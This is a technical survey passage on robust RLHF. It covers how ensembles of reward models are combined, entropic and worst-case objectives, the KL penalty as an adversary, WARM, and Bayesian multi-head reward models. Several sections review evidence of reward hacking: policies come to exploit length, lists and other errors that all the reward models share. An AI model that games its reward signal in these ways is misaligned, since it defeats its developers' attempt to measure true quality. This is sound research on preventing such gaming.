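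The choice of baseline still matters. If the developer subtracts only response A's score, instead of an average, the functions become (0, −2, −1.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). Both minima then favour A, because the subtraction removes all disagreement about A. Subtracting B's score likewise favours B. An average over many reference responses avoids this problem, but the developer has to estimate it from a sample, and sampling error shifts all of a function's scores for that prompt by the same amount.

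The scale of the rewards is less arbitrary than their level, because the Bradley-Terry formula ties each difference in reward to a probability. But a reward model can be overconfident, which stretches its scores and gives it more influence on the minimum.

### Rules for combining an ensemble

In practice the set is often an ensemble of K reward models trained separately on comparison data. Let R₁, …, R_K be their scores for one response. Hahami and colleagues discuss three rules for turning these scores into one reward, all from the work of Coste and colleagues:

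- the mean, μ̂ = (R₁ + … + R_K)/K
- the minimum, min Rᵢ
- the mean minus a variance penalty, μ̂ − λσ̂², where σ̂² is the sum of (Rᵢ − μ̂)² divided by K − 1

All three rules apply to one response at a time. In the example with two reward models, the mean gives (2, 2, 1.5) for A, B and C, and the minimum gives (1, 1, 1.5). The scores for A and B each have a variance of 2 and those for C have none, so the third rule gives (2 − 2λ, 2 − 2λ, 1.5) and favours C once λ exceeds 0.25.

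Of the three, only the mean works without aligning the models' reward levels, because adding a constant to one model's rewards for a prompt shifts the mean reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount. The variance can change by a different amount for each response. For example, adding 2 to r₂ lowers the variance for A to 0 and raises it for B to 8.

The variance penalty also treats an unusually high score like an unusually low one. If three models score a response 2, 2 and 8, the mean is 4 and the variance is 12, so with λ = 0.25 the response gets a reward of 1, below every score in the ensemble. The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

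### The entropic effective reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a single formula that has the three rules as special cases. They replace each response's score with a probability distribution p over possible rewards, which could come from an ensemble. The adversary may replace p with another distribution Q, but has to pay a price of β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

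min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The solution follows the same steps as the derivation of the optimal policy. Let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q\*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. The quantity in braces then equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β · log C. The divergence is zero when Q = Q\*, which leaves an effective reward of

−β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

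In finance this quantity is known as the entropic risk measure. As β grows, the adversary's price rises and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that p considers possible, which for an ensemble is the minimum score. Between these limits it can be expanded as

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p, and κ₃ is its third central moment, which measures asymmetry. For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the second is zero. The formula then matches the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

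An ensemble's scores are rarely Gaussian, and the Gaussian approximation can be very inaccurate when β is small. Response A has scores of 3 and 1, so its exact effective reward always lies between 1 and 2. The sample variance is 2, so the Gaussian approximation gives 2 − 1/β.

| β | Exact effective reward of A | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.00 |
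| 0.1 | 1.07 | −8.00 |

Below β = 1, the approximation gives A a lower reward than either model does. Dividing by K instead of K − 1 halves the variance and lowers this threshold to β = 0.5, but below that the approximation still gives A too low a reward. The approximation can also change the ranking of responses. C has a reward of 1.5 at every β, so at β = 1 the exact formula scores A slightly above C, while the approximation scores A below C.

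Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. They still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are too little data to estimate the shape of a distribution well, and even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. The exact formula also has problems with small samples. Its estimate tends to be too high, and a single low score can dominate it when β is small, but it stays within the range of the scores. A developer who prefers the Gaussian version could get the same protection by never letting the reward fall below the ensemble's minimum.

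The researchers present λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default that spares the developer from tuning λ. This holds only if the β that limits the adversary equals the β that keeps the policy near the reference. They set the two equal for simplicity but acknowledge that the coefficients play different roles and need not be equal. At β = 0.1, λ is 5, a heavy penalty that depends on how far the policy may move, not on how much the developer trusts the reward models.

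The same paper shows that uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. If the developer treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, the signs flip and the effective reward is β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. For A at β = 1 it is 2.43. A third developer, who trusts p and wants the highest expected true reward, should use the plain mean, because the objective is linear in the reward. The reason for pessimism is that p itself may be wrong, especially for responses unlike those in the comparison data.

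Hahami and colleagues' adversary chooses a new distribution for every response, so the entropic reward has the same weakness as the per-response minimum. The formula also works if the adversary chooses one distribution over reward functions and applies it to all responses. The developer then replaces the individual scores in the formula with the policy's average reward under each function. An even mix of A and B averages 2 under both functions, so its value stays at 2 for every β.

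### The KL penalty as an uncertainty set

Even ordinary RLHF with a single reward model protects the policy against some reward errors, because optimizing reward with a KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to optimizing against an adversary who may change the reward within certain limits.

Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y, with negative values for increases. The adversary may choose any Δ for which

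sum over y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

Define q(y) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(Δ(y)/β), so that Δ(y) = β · log(q(y)/π_ref(y|x)). The policy's average loss is then

E_π[Δ] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · E_π[log(π/q)]

The last average cannot be negative, because q sums to at most one. The adversary can therefore take away at most β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and does so by choosing q = π. This means that

min over allowed Δ of E_π[r − Δ] = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

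The right-hand side is the standard RLHF objective. The policy's average reward is at least this value under every reward function r − Δ in the family.

Eysenbach and Levine proved an early version of this result in their 2019 paper for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Their example has two options with rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy chooses the first 73% of the time. Oddly, the worst case in the corresponding set raises both rewards to 2.31.

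*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the missing reference policy. With a KL penalty towards an even choice between the options, the worst case gives both a reward of 1.62, lowering the first by 0.38 and raising the second by 0.62. The paper also shows that the worst case for an optimal policy always makes the options it uses equally good.

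In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka extended the link between penalties and reward robustness to any convex penalty. Derman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from a set of rewards to the penalty it implies. For the KL penalty, their construction corresponds to a set that is smaller than the one Brekelmans and colleagues describe and has a different shape. The same training objective can therefore support more than one claim about what it protects against.

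The KL family depends on how likely the reference policy is to write each response, and it doesn't account for where the reward model is likely to be wrong. The constraint allows the reward for any single response to fall by at most β · log(1/π_ref(y|x)). At β = 0.1, a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times can lose up to 1.4 points, while one that it writes half the time can lose at most 0.07. The penalty therefore protects against large errors on unusual responses but hardly at all against errors on common ones. If half the reference policy's answers are long and the reward model overrates all of them by half a point, the true reward is outside the family.

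Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, find that the entropy bonus gives robustness only when its coefficient is relatively large, and they do not claim it is the best robust method available. A larger β in RLHF likewise widens the family of rewards but also lowers the value the objective guarantees.

### What a further set adds

In the three-response example, the KL penalty does little to address the disagreement between r₁ and r₂. If the developer trains on r₁ alone with β = 1, the objective reaches 2.21, and the policy's average reward is 2.55 under r₁ but only 1.28 under r₂.

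Moving from r₁ to r₂ requires Δ = (2, −2, 0), for which the constraint's sum is (e² + e⁻² + 1)/3 = 2.84. This is too large, and no finite β would bring it down to 1. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum exceeds 1 for any nonzero Δ that averages zero over the reference policy's responses. So once the developer has made the functions' reference averages equal, the KL family around r₁ contains no other function with that average.

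The family contains r₂ with 1.04 or more added to every score. Subtracting that constant from the guaranteed 2.21 leaves a guarantee of 1.16 under the original r₂, which is below the 1.83 that the reference policy averages under r₂ without training.

Adding r₂ to the set changes the direction of training. Take r₁ as the nominal reward and use the function-level minimum. A policy's worst-case value is its average under r₁ minus

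2 · max(0, π(A) − π(B))

The set penalizes preferring A to B, the preference that the data do not support. With the KL penalty as well, the policy's average reward is 1.88 under either reward function. It loses 0.67 points if r₁ is true and gains 0.60 if r₂ is true.

Combining the uncertainty set with the KL penalty also protects against a larger family of rewards, which includes every function in the set with any allowed Δ applied to it. A well-chosen set complements the penalty by covering errors on responses that the reference policy gives often. A set adds little if its members differ only on responses that the penalty already makes rare.

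### Weighting the nominal reward

Whether the trade of 0.67 points for 0.60 is worthwhile depends on how likely r₂ is, which a pure worst case ignores. Yan and colleagues therefore adapt Xu and Mannor's weighted objective. Let r̂ be the nominal reward:

- J_perform = E[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
- J_robust = min over r in R of E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
- J_λ = λ · J_perform + (1 − λ) · J_robust

This λ runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the λ in the variance penalty. At λ = 1 the objective is ordinary RLHF, and at λ = 0 it is the pure worst-case objective.

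The nominal term is the same whichever function the adversary picks, so it can move inside the minimum:

J_λ = min over r in R of E[λr̂ + (1 − λ)r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The weighted objective is therefore equivalent to a pure worst-case objective over a smaller set, in which each reward function is moved a fraction λ of the way towards the nominal reward. For instance, with r₁ as the nominal reward and λ = 0.4, r₂ becomes (1.8, 2.2, 1.5). The guarantee covers only this smaller set, which may no longer contain the true reward.

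The best policy can change abruptly as λ increases. In the example without a KL penalty, the even mix of A and B is optimal for every λ below 0.5, and always answering A is optimal above 0.5. At that point, the optimal policy's value under r₁ jumps from 2 to 3, while its worst-case value falls from 2 to 1. The KL penalty smooths the jump. With β = 1, A's share stays at 38% up to λ = 0.5, then rises to 46% at λ = 0.6 and 74% at λ = 1.

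A per-response version gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1 + 2λ, 1 and 1.5, so without a KL penalty it switches from C to A as λ rises past 0.25. At λ = 0.4 it always answers A, while the function-level version still mixes A and B evenly, so a value of λ that works for one objective may not suit the other.

Yan and colleagues repeat Xu and Mannor's objections to a pure worst case and add that specifying an accurate uncertainty set is especially hard for language models. The example supports the objection that optimizing for the worst case gives mediocre results. If the developer thinks r₁ is nine times as likely as r₂, always answering A has an expected reward of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2 for the even mix. Optimizing for the worst case therefore gives up 0.8 points on average to avoid a 10% chance of a reward of 1.

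The main argument for the pure worst case is that it gives the highest possible guarantee over the uncertainty set the developer believes in. That matters most when a bad result is hard to reverse, or when there is no more reason to trust the nominal reward than the alternatives. Yan and colleagues also suggest why caution may do little harm in language tasks. Most prompts have several good answers, so a policy that wrongly avoids one can still find another, while a policy that pursues a wrongly rewarded answer may end up reward hacking.

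Weighting pulls every reward function in the uncertainty set towards the nominal reward by the same fraction, however plausible the function is. A developer who thinks some of the functions are implausible would do better to remove them and keep the full worst case over the rest. Weighting makes more sense when the developer trusts the nominal reward but cannot say which alternatives are implausible.

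The developer has to choose λ by judgement or by testing, because the comparisons used to fit the reward models do not determine it. Testing takes a lot of compute, since each value needs a separate training run. Yan and colleagues ran PPO at six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

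## Building the set from an ensemble of reward models

The simplest uncertainty set is an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons. The models all fit the data about equally well, but they can assign different scores where the data don't determine the reward. The spread of these scores serves as a measure of uncertainty.

The true reward will almost never be identical to one of a handful of trained networks, so the strict condition for a worst-case guarantee fails. Taking the lowest score for each response requires a weaker condition, that at least one member does not overrate that response. That member can differ between responses. The lowest score is then never above the true reward, so the policy's average lowest score is at most its average true reward.

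How much an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors coincide. Suppose each of five members overrates half of all responses. If their errors are independent, all five overrate about 1 response in 32. If their errors are identical, all five overrate 1 in 2, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Even 1 in 32 is a lot under heavy optimization, because 12,500 sampled responses would include about 390 that every member overrates. The main practical question is therefore how to make the members' errors differ.

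### What can differ between members

The easiest way to make the ensemble's members differ is to change the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting values of the reward model's output layer and the order of the training comparisons. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) also varies the learning rate and other training settings, and starts some members from earlier checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning run.

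Members can also learn from different parts of the data. Coste and colleagues decided against this because reward models trained on less data had higher validation loss and performed worse.

Another option, which takes more compute, is to pretrain each member's starting network separately, with a different seed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Helping or Herding?*, pretraining five networks from scratch at each of three sizes. A developer can instead use base models from different families, which also differ in architecture and training data. These members may also differ in accuracy, and a weak member that gives good responses low scores can determine the minimum score for those responses.

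An ensemble takes less memory if its members share most of the network. One design gives each member its own linear output layer on top of a common network. Another gives each member a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, about 0.8% as many.

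| What differs | Training for each extra member | Extra memory when scoring | Extra passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | One linear layer | A few thousand weights | None |
| Low-rank adapter | The adapter | About 1% of a model | One |
| Fine-tuning seed, settings or data | Full fine-tuning | A whole model | One |
| Base model family | Full fine-tuning | A whole model | One |
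| Pretraining seed | Pretraining and fine-tuning | A whole model | One |

A reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five takes up 70. PPO also needs memory for the policy, the reference policy and the value network.

An ensemble whose members share one network and differ only in their output layers saves memory, but the members all use the same internal features, so they cannot disagree about anything those features leave out. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models built from merged expert networks, cites an earlier comparison in which adapter ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. However, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reports that training only adapters worked poorly, because the underlying network had never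 learned to predict rewards.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

The members' scores also need a common level at each prompt, because the comparisons leave that level undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues set it while training the reward models, by adding a small penalty to the loss for each comparison:

η · (r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))², with η = 0.01

Let m be the midpoint of the two scores and g the gap between them. The penalty equals 4ηm², while the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on g. If each response appears in only one comparison, a flexible enough model can make m zero without changing the best-fitting gap. A score of zero then means that a response is as good as the average of the two being compared.

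This adds no computation during policy training, whereas centring on the reference policy's average requires sampling responses for each prompt. But the zero point depends on which models wrote the responses in the comparison data. It is also set directly only for the training prompts, and the reward models have to generalize it to new ones. Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", have no free constant, so they need no adjustment.

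### A test with simulated labellers

In October 2023, Coste and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in RLHF. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The proxy reward models, also from Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward model was an existing one trained on human preferences.

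After supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers, the policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers ran the experiment both with these clean labels and with the 25% label noise described earlier. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models ranked 60% to 75% of validation pairs correctly.

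Coste and colleagues combined the ensemble's rewards in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty. They compared each with the average result of optimizing against each member alone. They tested best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single models when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

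These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a preference-based gold score is arbitrary. The share of prompts on which the ensemble's final answer beat the single model's is more informative. With noisy labels and the same proxies, this share was 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty, so averaging accounted for nearly all of the gain on this measure. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the ensembles won more often: 72.3% of the time for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty.

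Taking the minimum or penalizing variance made more difference under PPO. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy reward models, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against single models, the minimum 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. With the largest proxy reward models, the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%.

Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

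Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the result. When PPO maximized the mean on noisy data, the variance between the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some members overrated, and the penalty removed most of the reward for doing so.

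Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little. The ensembles also remained effective with 35% label noise and when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Replacing the ensemble with the best single model would have been difficult, because validation loss did not predict which models were vulnerable to overoptimization. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while some with lower losses were.

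The experiment suits ensembles because its reward models' errors came only from limited data, limited model size and random label noise. As in Gao and colleagues' study, bias in the gold model's labels could not count as an error.

The sample answers suggest that optimizing against ensembles did not prevent policies from making up facts. In response to a question about the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model wrote over and over that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policies optimized against ensembles avoided this repetition, but their answers placed the same airport anywhere from 10.7 to 70 miles away. Policies this small may not have learned the correct distance.

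### A test with human preferences and different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google published a less favourable result two months later. They used human preference data for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. In a third task, the policy summarized news articles and was rewarded for staying consistent with the source. The reward models for this task were trained on labels indicating whether one text follows from another.

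The researchers pretrained five networks at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) in the style of T5, an earlier Google language model. They fine-tuned each network with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest models ranked 71.4% of the Reddit pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

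The models differed much more when picking the best of many responses. Given 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest models chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared the same pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not. Selection raised the average score by 2.21 points when measured by the model that did the selecting, 1.96 by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 by models with different pretraining. A second reward model with the same pretraining is therefore a weaker check on the first than one with different pretraining.

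To compare ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger T5 reward model on the same preferences and used it as the judge. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat a response from the starting policy, using reward models of 3 billion parameters:

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
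| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Different pretraining seeds helped more than different fine-tuning seeds. The mean beat the minimum except for some of the smaller models, where the minimum did slightly better. For example, the 220-million-parameter pretraining ensemble on Reddit summaries scored 72.7% with the minimum and 72.1% with the mean. This differs from Coste and colleagues' finding that the mean can overoptimize, but the selection pressure here was much lower. Choosing the best of 64 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2, compared with 8.4 in their experiment.

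PPO moved the policies further, and overoptimization appeared. The next table shows the judge's average score for assistant replies when the researchers trained with the 220-million-parameter reward models and halved the weight of the KL penalty:

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
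| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every score fell as the policy gained more freedom, but the pretraining ensembles' scores fell least. Subtracting the standard deviation, a cautious rule similar to the variance penalty, made the pretraining ensemble perform worse here. With the two larger reward model sizes, the pretraining ensembles' scores did not decline, at least according to this judge.

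The judge may have shared the reward models' errors, since it was trained on the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, to compare the responses as well. Its comparisons confirmed that ensembles did better than single models but showed more reward hacking under PPO. On the news summaries, ensembles of either kind helped little.

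### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that their best ensembles had failed to prevent. They found five:

- About half of the assistant's replies contained lists after training, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for consistency became very short.
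- Those news summaries also left out most of the numbers.

The separately trained ensemble members all rewarded lists, longer Reddit summaries, and short news summaries without figures. Lists were about as common among rejected replies as among preferred ones, so the data did not obviously favour them. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training greatly exaggerated this difference. Short news summaries without figures are safe because they make few claims that could contradict the article.

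A small example shows why no rule for combining the scores can solve this problem by itself. Let q be a response's true reward and ℓ its length in hundreds of words, both measured relative to the reference policy's average. Three reward models judge quality perfectly but also reward length:

- r₁ = q + 0.4ℓ
- r₂ = q + 0.5ℓ
- r₃ = q + 0.6ℓ

A good response of average length has q = 0.5 and ℓ = 0, so every model scores it 0.5. A poor response that is 300 words longer has q = −0.5 and ℓ = 3, and the models score it 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The poor response scores higher under both the mean and the minimum. It also scores higher with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, which lowers its mean score only from 1.0 to 0.955.

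At that λ, extra length raises the penalized score by 0.5ℓ − 0.005ℓ². The gain peaks at ℓ = 50, so the penalty discourages further length only once a response is 5,000 words longer than average.

The disagreement between the models measures only the part of their error that they don't share. Suppose their errors have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ. The expected variance between the scores is then (1 − ρ)σ², while the variance of the error in the mean of K models is

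ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging fifty reduces it to 51%. Adding members makes the estimate of disagreement more precise, but it does not reveal the shared error.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization drives the policy to produce outputs far from that data, where the reward models may all err in the same direction.

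If the developer adds a fourth function that is corrected for length, r₄ = q, the poor response has a minimum of −0.5 and ranks below the good one. Ranking by the mean would still put the poor response first, at 0.625. The minimum is therefore most useful when the developer has deliberately included a function without the suspected error. If the ensemble contains only models trained in the same way, taking the minimum may lose some of the benefit of averaging while protecting against little.

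### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, which led to an alternative that averages their weights into a single model. *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks often produces a better network than selecting the best one, with no extra computation at inference. Ramé and colleagues applied this idea to reward models and called the result WARM (weight averaged reward models).

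They fine-tune M reward models from the same pretrained network, average each weight across the M models, and use the resulting single network to score responses. To see why this can work, let φ̄ be the average weights and φᵢ = φ̄ + δᵢ the weights of model i. For small δᵢ, the score of model i is approximately

r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · δᵢ

The deviations δᵢ sum to zero, so the second term disappears when we average over the models. The mean of the M scores is therefore close to the score of the averaged network, with an error that depends on the squares of the deviations. The approximation requires the models to be close to one another. It fails for networks trained from scratch, so a developer cannot average the weights of models with different pretraining, even though ensembles of such models worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

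Ramé and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, using a large language model to label preferences. On 92,000 new comparisons, the averaged network was about as accurate as the average of the separate models' scores, and sometimes slightly more so. A policy trained on it won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on a single reward model. The same language model labelled the training data and judged these comparisons, so we cannot tell from this result whether the policy exploited that model's biases. In PPO-style training, averaging more models raised the peak score and delayed the later decline, but did not prevent it.

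The researchers argue that averaging weights keeps the patterns that all the fine-tuning runs learn and weakens those that only some of them learn. This would make the averaged network more robust to random label errors, since each run memorizes the wrong labels differently. By the same argument, a bias towards length would survive if every run learned it. In the example above, an averaged network would score responses as q + 0.5ℓ.

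WARM also produces only one score per response. A developer therefore cannot take a minimum across scores or penalize disagreement between them, so WARM improves the nominal reward but no longer provides an uncertainty set. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up information about the distribution of rewards in exchange for robustness. A developer could use the averaged network as the nominal reward and keep the separate models as the set around it, but would then have to run all of them.

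According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind used improved versions of WARM and two other techniques in the reinforcement learning for this family of open models. The averaged reward models were trained on human feedback, and other rewards came from code execution and known answers to mathematics problems. The largest model scored 1338 in a preliminary ranking based on blind human comparisons, up from 1220 for its predecessor, Gemma 2. Many parts of the training process changed between the two, so this improvement is weak evidence of how much weight averaging contributed.

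### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives a further reason to expect shared errors. It trained reward models on human preferences after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50%, where the labels contain no information about quality. Random label noise can therefore cause a systematic error by making a reward model rely more on superficial features. The experiment used single models, but ensemble members trained on the same noisy labels from the same starting network could well make the same error.

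The damage is also hard to notice. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 points, but the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses fell by half at a noise level of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum gives mixed results because it discards every score but one, which is wasteful when an ensemble is small or its members are alike. The minimum makes more sense if the developer expects the reward models to be badly wrong in an unknown direction.

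They add that a variance penalty helps only if the variance reflects real uncertainty. Standard comparison data make this less likely, because a response that 51% of people prefer can receive the same label as one that 99% prefer. They suggest collecting degrees of confidence instead, which a language model can easily provide when it acts as the labeller.

These findings fit the early evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not remove errors their members share. They support it only indirectly, because Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and *Aligning to Illusions* did not test ensembles. Coste and colleagues' more optimistic conclusion that a cautious ensemble with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimization has less support. It comes from an experiment whose labels had no systematic bias, and Eisenstein and colleagues did not reproduce it with human preferences.

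## Reward-robust RLHF with a multi-head Bayesian reward model

Yan and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Baichuan AI published their reward-robust method in September 2024. They criticized Coste and colleagues' ensembles for describing uncertainty only through the variance between members. Their Bayesian reward model ensemble (BRME) uses five reward heads on one shared network to supply both parts of the weighted objective, a nominal reward and an explicit uncertainty set.

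The researchers expected any reward model to be imperfect, partly because labellers disagree. In their test on 209 pairs of responses, trained in-house annotators and annotators from the general public gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. GPT-4 then labelled 85 pairs and agreed with the in-house annotators on 64%. The paper presents this as a drop from 70%, but the figures aren't comparable because the researchers picked the 85 pairs mainly from cases where the two human groups had disagreed.

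### How the five heads learn

The researchers first fit an ordinary single-head reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then train the five-head model to match scores computed from the single-head model. Each head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every response, and its reward is μ + aσ, where a is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The researchers shuffle the comparisons and assign each one to a single head, so every head learns from 20% of the data.

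For each comparison, let p̂ be the probability that the single-head model gives to the labeller's choice. The head should then produce these rewards:

- α · (p̂ − ½) for the preferred response
- α · (½ − p̂) for the rejected response

The constant α sets the scale of the targets. With α = 1 and p̂ = 0.8, the targets are 0.3 and −0.3. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

The two targets for a pair always sum to zero, which gives all five heads a common level, much as Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty does. The targets also compress large differences in the single-head model's scores. Responses scored one point apart get targets that differ by 0.46α. For responses scored three points apart, the difference is 0.91α, and it can never exceed α.

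The labeller's choice has no direct effect in the second stage. If the labeller had picked the other response, p̂ would become 1 − p̂ and the two responses would swap roles, so each would keep the same target. Human preferences therefore reach the five heads only through the single-head model. If that model overrates long answers, so do the targets of every head. The heads can still disagree, because each is trained on a different fifth of the data, but their disagreement mostly reflects how closely each has copied the single-head model and is little evidence of whether that model is right. Shared errors are therefore a worse problem than in an ensemble whose members each learn from the human labels.

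To score a new response, the developer runs it through all five heads. Suppose they give the following values:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Head 2 has the smallest standard deviation, so its mean of 0.25 becomes the nominal reward. Head 3 has the lowest mean, 0.10. At λ = 0.4, the policy receives 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16.

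This calculation takes the lowest reward across heads for each response, whereas the paper's formula averages the policy's reward under each head and then takes the lowest average. Yan and colleagues give no procedure for estimating these averages, so their experiments appear to test the per-response objective, which is the more pessimistic of the two.

The nominal reward also comes from different heads for different responses. When λ = 1, which the paper calls standard RLHF, the policy therefore trains on rewards from five heads rather than from one conventional reward model.

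### Whether the standard deviation shows confidence

Yan and colleagues select the nominal head by its standard deviation because they take a small σ to mean that the head is confident. The loss gives little support for this. For a response with target t, the squared error averaged over the random draw a is

E[(μ + aσ − t)²] = (μ − t)² + σ²

The cross term disappears because a has mean zero, and the last term is σ² because a² has mean one. The loss is therefore lowest at σ = 0, however wrong μ is. If the target is 1 and σ is 0.5, a head with μ = 1 has a loss of 0.25, and a head with μ = 0 has a loss of 1.25. Reducing σ to zero lowers both losses by 0.25.

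According to the paper, σ shrinks during training as the head becomes more confident, because the average gradient with respect to σ is positive. But that gradient is 2σ, which doesn't depend on μ or t, so nothing in the loss makes σ larger where the head is wrong. At most, σ indicates how much the head has trained on similar responses. It could stay larger on unfamiliar text, which would be useful.

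Training with a Gaussian likelihood would link a head's predicted standard deviation σ to the size of its error. Up to a constant, the loss is log σ + (μ − t)²/(2σ²), where μ is the predicted mean and t is the target. For a given error, this loss is lowest when σ equals |μ − t|, so a head that is typically off by one point would learn a σ of about 1.

BRME is also Bayesian only in a loose sense. A Bayesian model normally has a probability distribution over its parameters, which is updated with data. The reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, treats the weights of its final layer as random variables. BRME has fixed weights, and only its output is a distribution. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, lists BRME under both ensembles of linear heads and mean-variance estimation, a method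 for capturing randomness in the labels. But a fixed model computes the targets for BRME's heads, so the heads are never trained on the random errors in the labels.

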